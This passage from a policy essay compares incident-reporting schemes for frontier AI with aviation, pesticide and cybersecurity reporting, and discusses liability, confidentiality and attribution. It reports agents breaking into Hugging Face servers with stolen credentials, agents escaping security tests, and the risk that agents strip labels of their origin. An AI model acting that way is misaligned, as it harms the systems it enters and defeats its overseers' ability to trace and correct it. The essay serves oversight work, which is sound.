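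However, punishment does discourage candour. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured only what physicians said they would do, and a doctor's fears differ from a company's calculations. But companies also cite legal risk as a reason not to report.

Existing schemes deal with the conflict by limiting what they protect.

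| Scheme | What the reporter gains | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | The FAA waives the penalty | The finding of a violation; deliberate acts, crimes and accidents |
| FAA policy for companies | No civil penalty | Violations that the company did not detect, disclose and correct itself |
| Moran's bill | Governments and plaintiffs cannot use the report against the developer | Liability that others can prove from independent information |

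CIRCIA has protections too. The Record reports that public disclosure laws will not apply to companies' reports, and Jaikaran mentions protection in judicial proceedings.

The rules that protect pilots would probably have covered few of the 2026 intrusions. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it deliberately ran them without filters, so a strict reviewer might not consider the attack inadvertent. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access looks more like an honest mistake. Even an honest mistake could lose protection under the exclusion for crimes if prosecutors treated an agent's break-in as the developer's offence.

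Protecting only the report, as Moran's bill would, seems the better choice for AI. The authority learns what happened, the victim can still seek compensation, and lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI can still go ahead. Companies would still have some reason not to report, since a report may show officials where to look for independent evidence.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability safe harbours if reporting becomes part of wider regulation. For a framework based on developers' own commitments, it suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. If a company had deposited $100 million and could recover $20 million a year, for instance, hiding an incident would put the remaining instalments at risk. This incentive would work only if someone could discover the concealment,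 so the scheme would also need audits or searches of the company's logs.

### Few developers, trade secrets and unidentified agents

NASA receives more than 100,000 aviation reports a year and can hide the identity of one pilot among thousands, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. A report of an agent escaping from an unusual security test might identify the company even without its name, especially to competitors who know its work. Confidentiality would therefore have to depend on restricting who may read a report rather than on removing names.

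Having few developers and few serious cases also has advantages. An investigator could examine each case in depth, and the government would have to persuade far fewer companies than the rail regulator did. But a single refusal would matter more, because if one of six developers stayed out of a voluntary scheme, officials might lose sight of a large share of the most capable models.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. An investigator who wants to know why an agent left its test may need the model's training data, its instructions and its internal records, which developers are reluctant to share. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join a voluntary scheme as readily as airlines did, partly because competition discourages sharing. Aviation's other voluntary programmes also involve labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry, and cooperation as close as that between the FAA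 and airlines could give AI companies undue influence over their regulator. An investigating body with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality could obtain secret material without publishing it. Rivals can at least agree on terms for exchanging sensitive information, as they did in the Forum's agreement, which limits each recipient to specified safety and security uses.

The pilots' scheme is also limited as a model because a pilot who descends too far knows who was flying, whereas a company whose server an agent has entered may not know which developer to call. Pesticide poisoning is a closer comparison, because the harm can appear far from the producer, among people who don't know its cause. American authorities collect reports about pesticides from farm workers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and poison control centres. An AI scheme could likewise accept reports from victims who can't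 name the model and compare them with reports from developers and testers.

Pooling reports can also improve coverage. One study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic employees alone supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that other people had also filed.

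In July, Hugging Face found an outside account used by the agents and the name of an OpenAI server. An authority that already held reports from OpenAI about its escaping agents might have made the connection before the two companies did on 20 July. For that to happen, OpenAI would have had to report the earlier events, and both companies' reports would have had to reach the same office. At present, a victim might report to CISA and a developer to Cal OES or the EU's AI Office. American cybersecurity reporting is already split among at least 45 requirements across 22 federal agencies. One alternative is the approach of the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and other events at one contact point and passes them to the right agency.

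Victims would also have to know about the scheme. In a European poll, 81% of consumers with a faulty product complained to the shop or service provider and only 10% to a government agency. Companies under attack may behave similarly. Hugging Face contacted Modal to get the agents shut out, although it also told law enforcement.

GovAI's call for better attribution would help if agents carried a reliable sign of their origin. But agents that use stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did, appear under someone else's identity, and an agent might remove any label it could control. Developers' own records are less vulnerable to these problems. If developers kept a searchable log of every outside system their agents contacted, an authority could ask each developer whether its agents had connected to a victim's server on a given date. There are so few frontier developers that it could ask them all in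 a day, but their logs would not cover a freely downloadable model running on someone else's machines.
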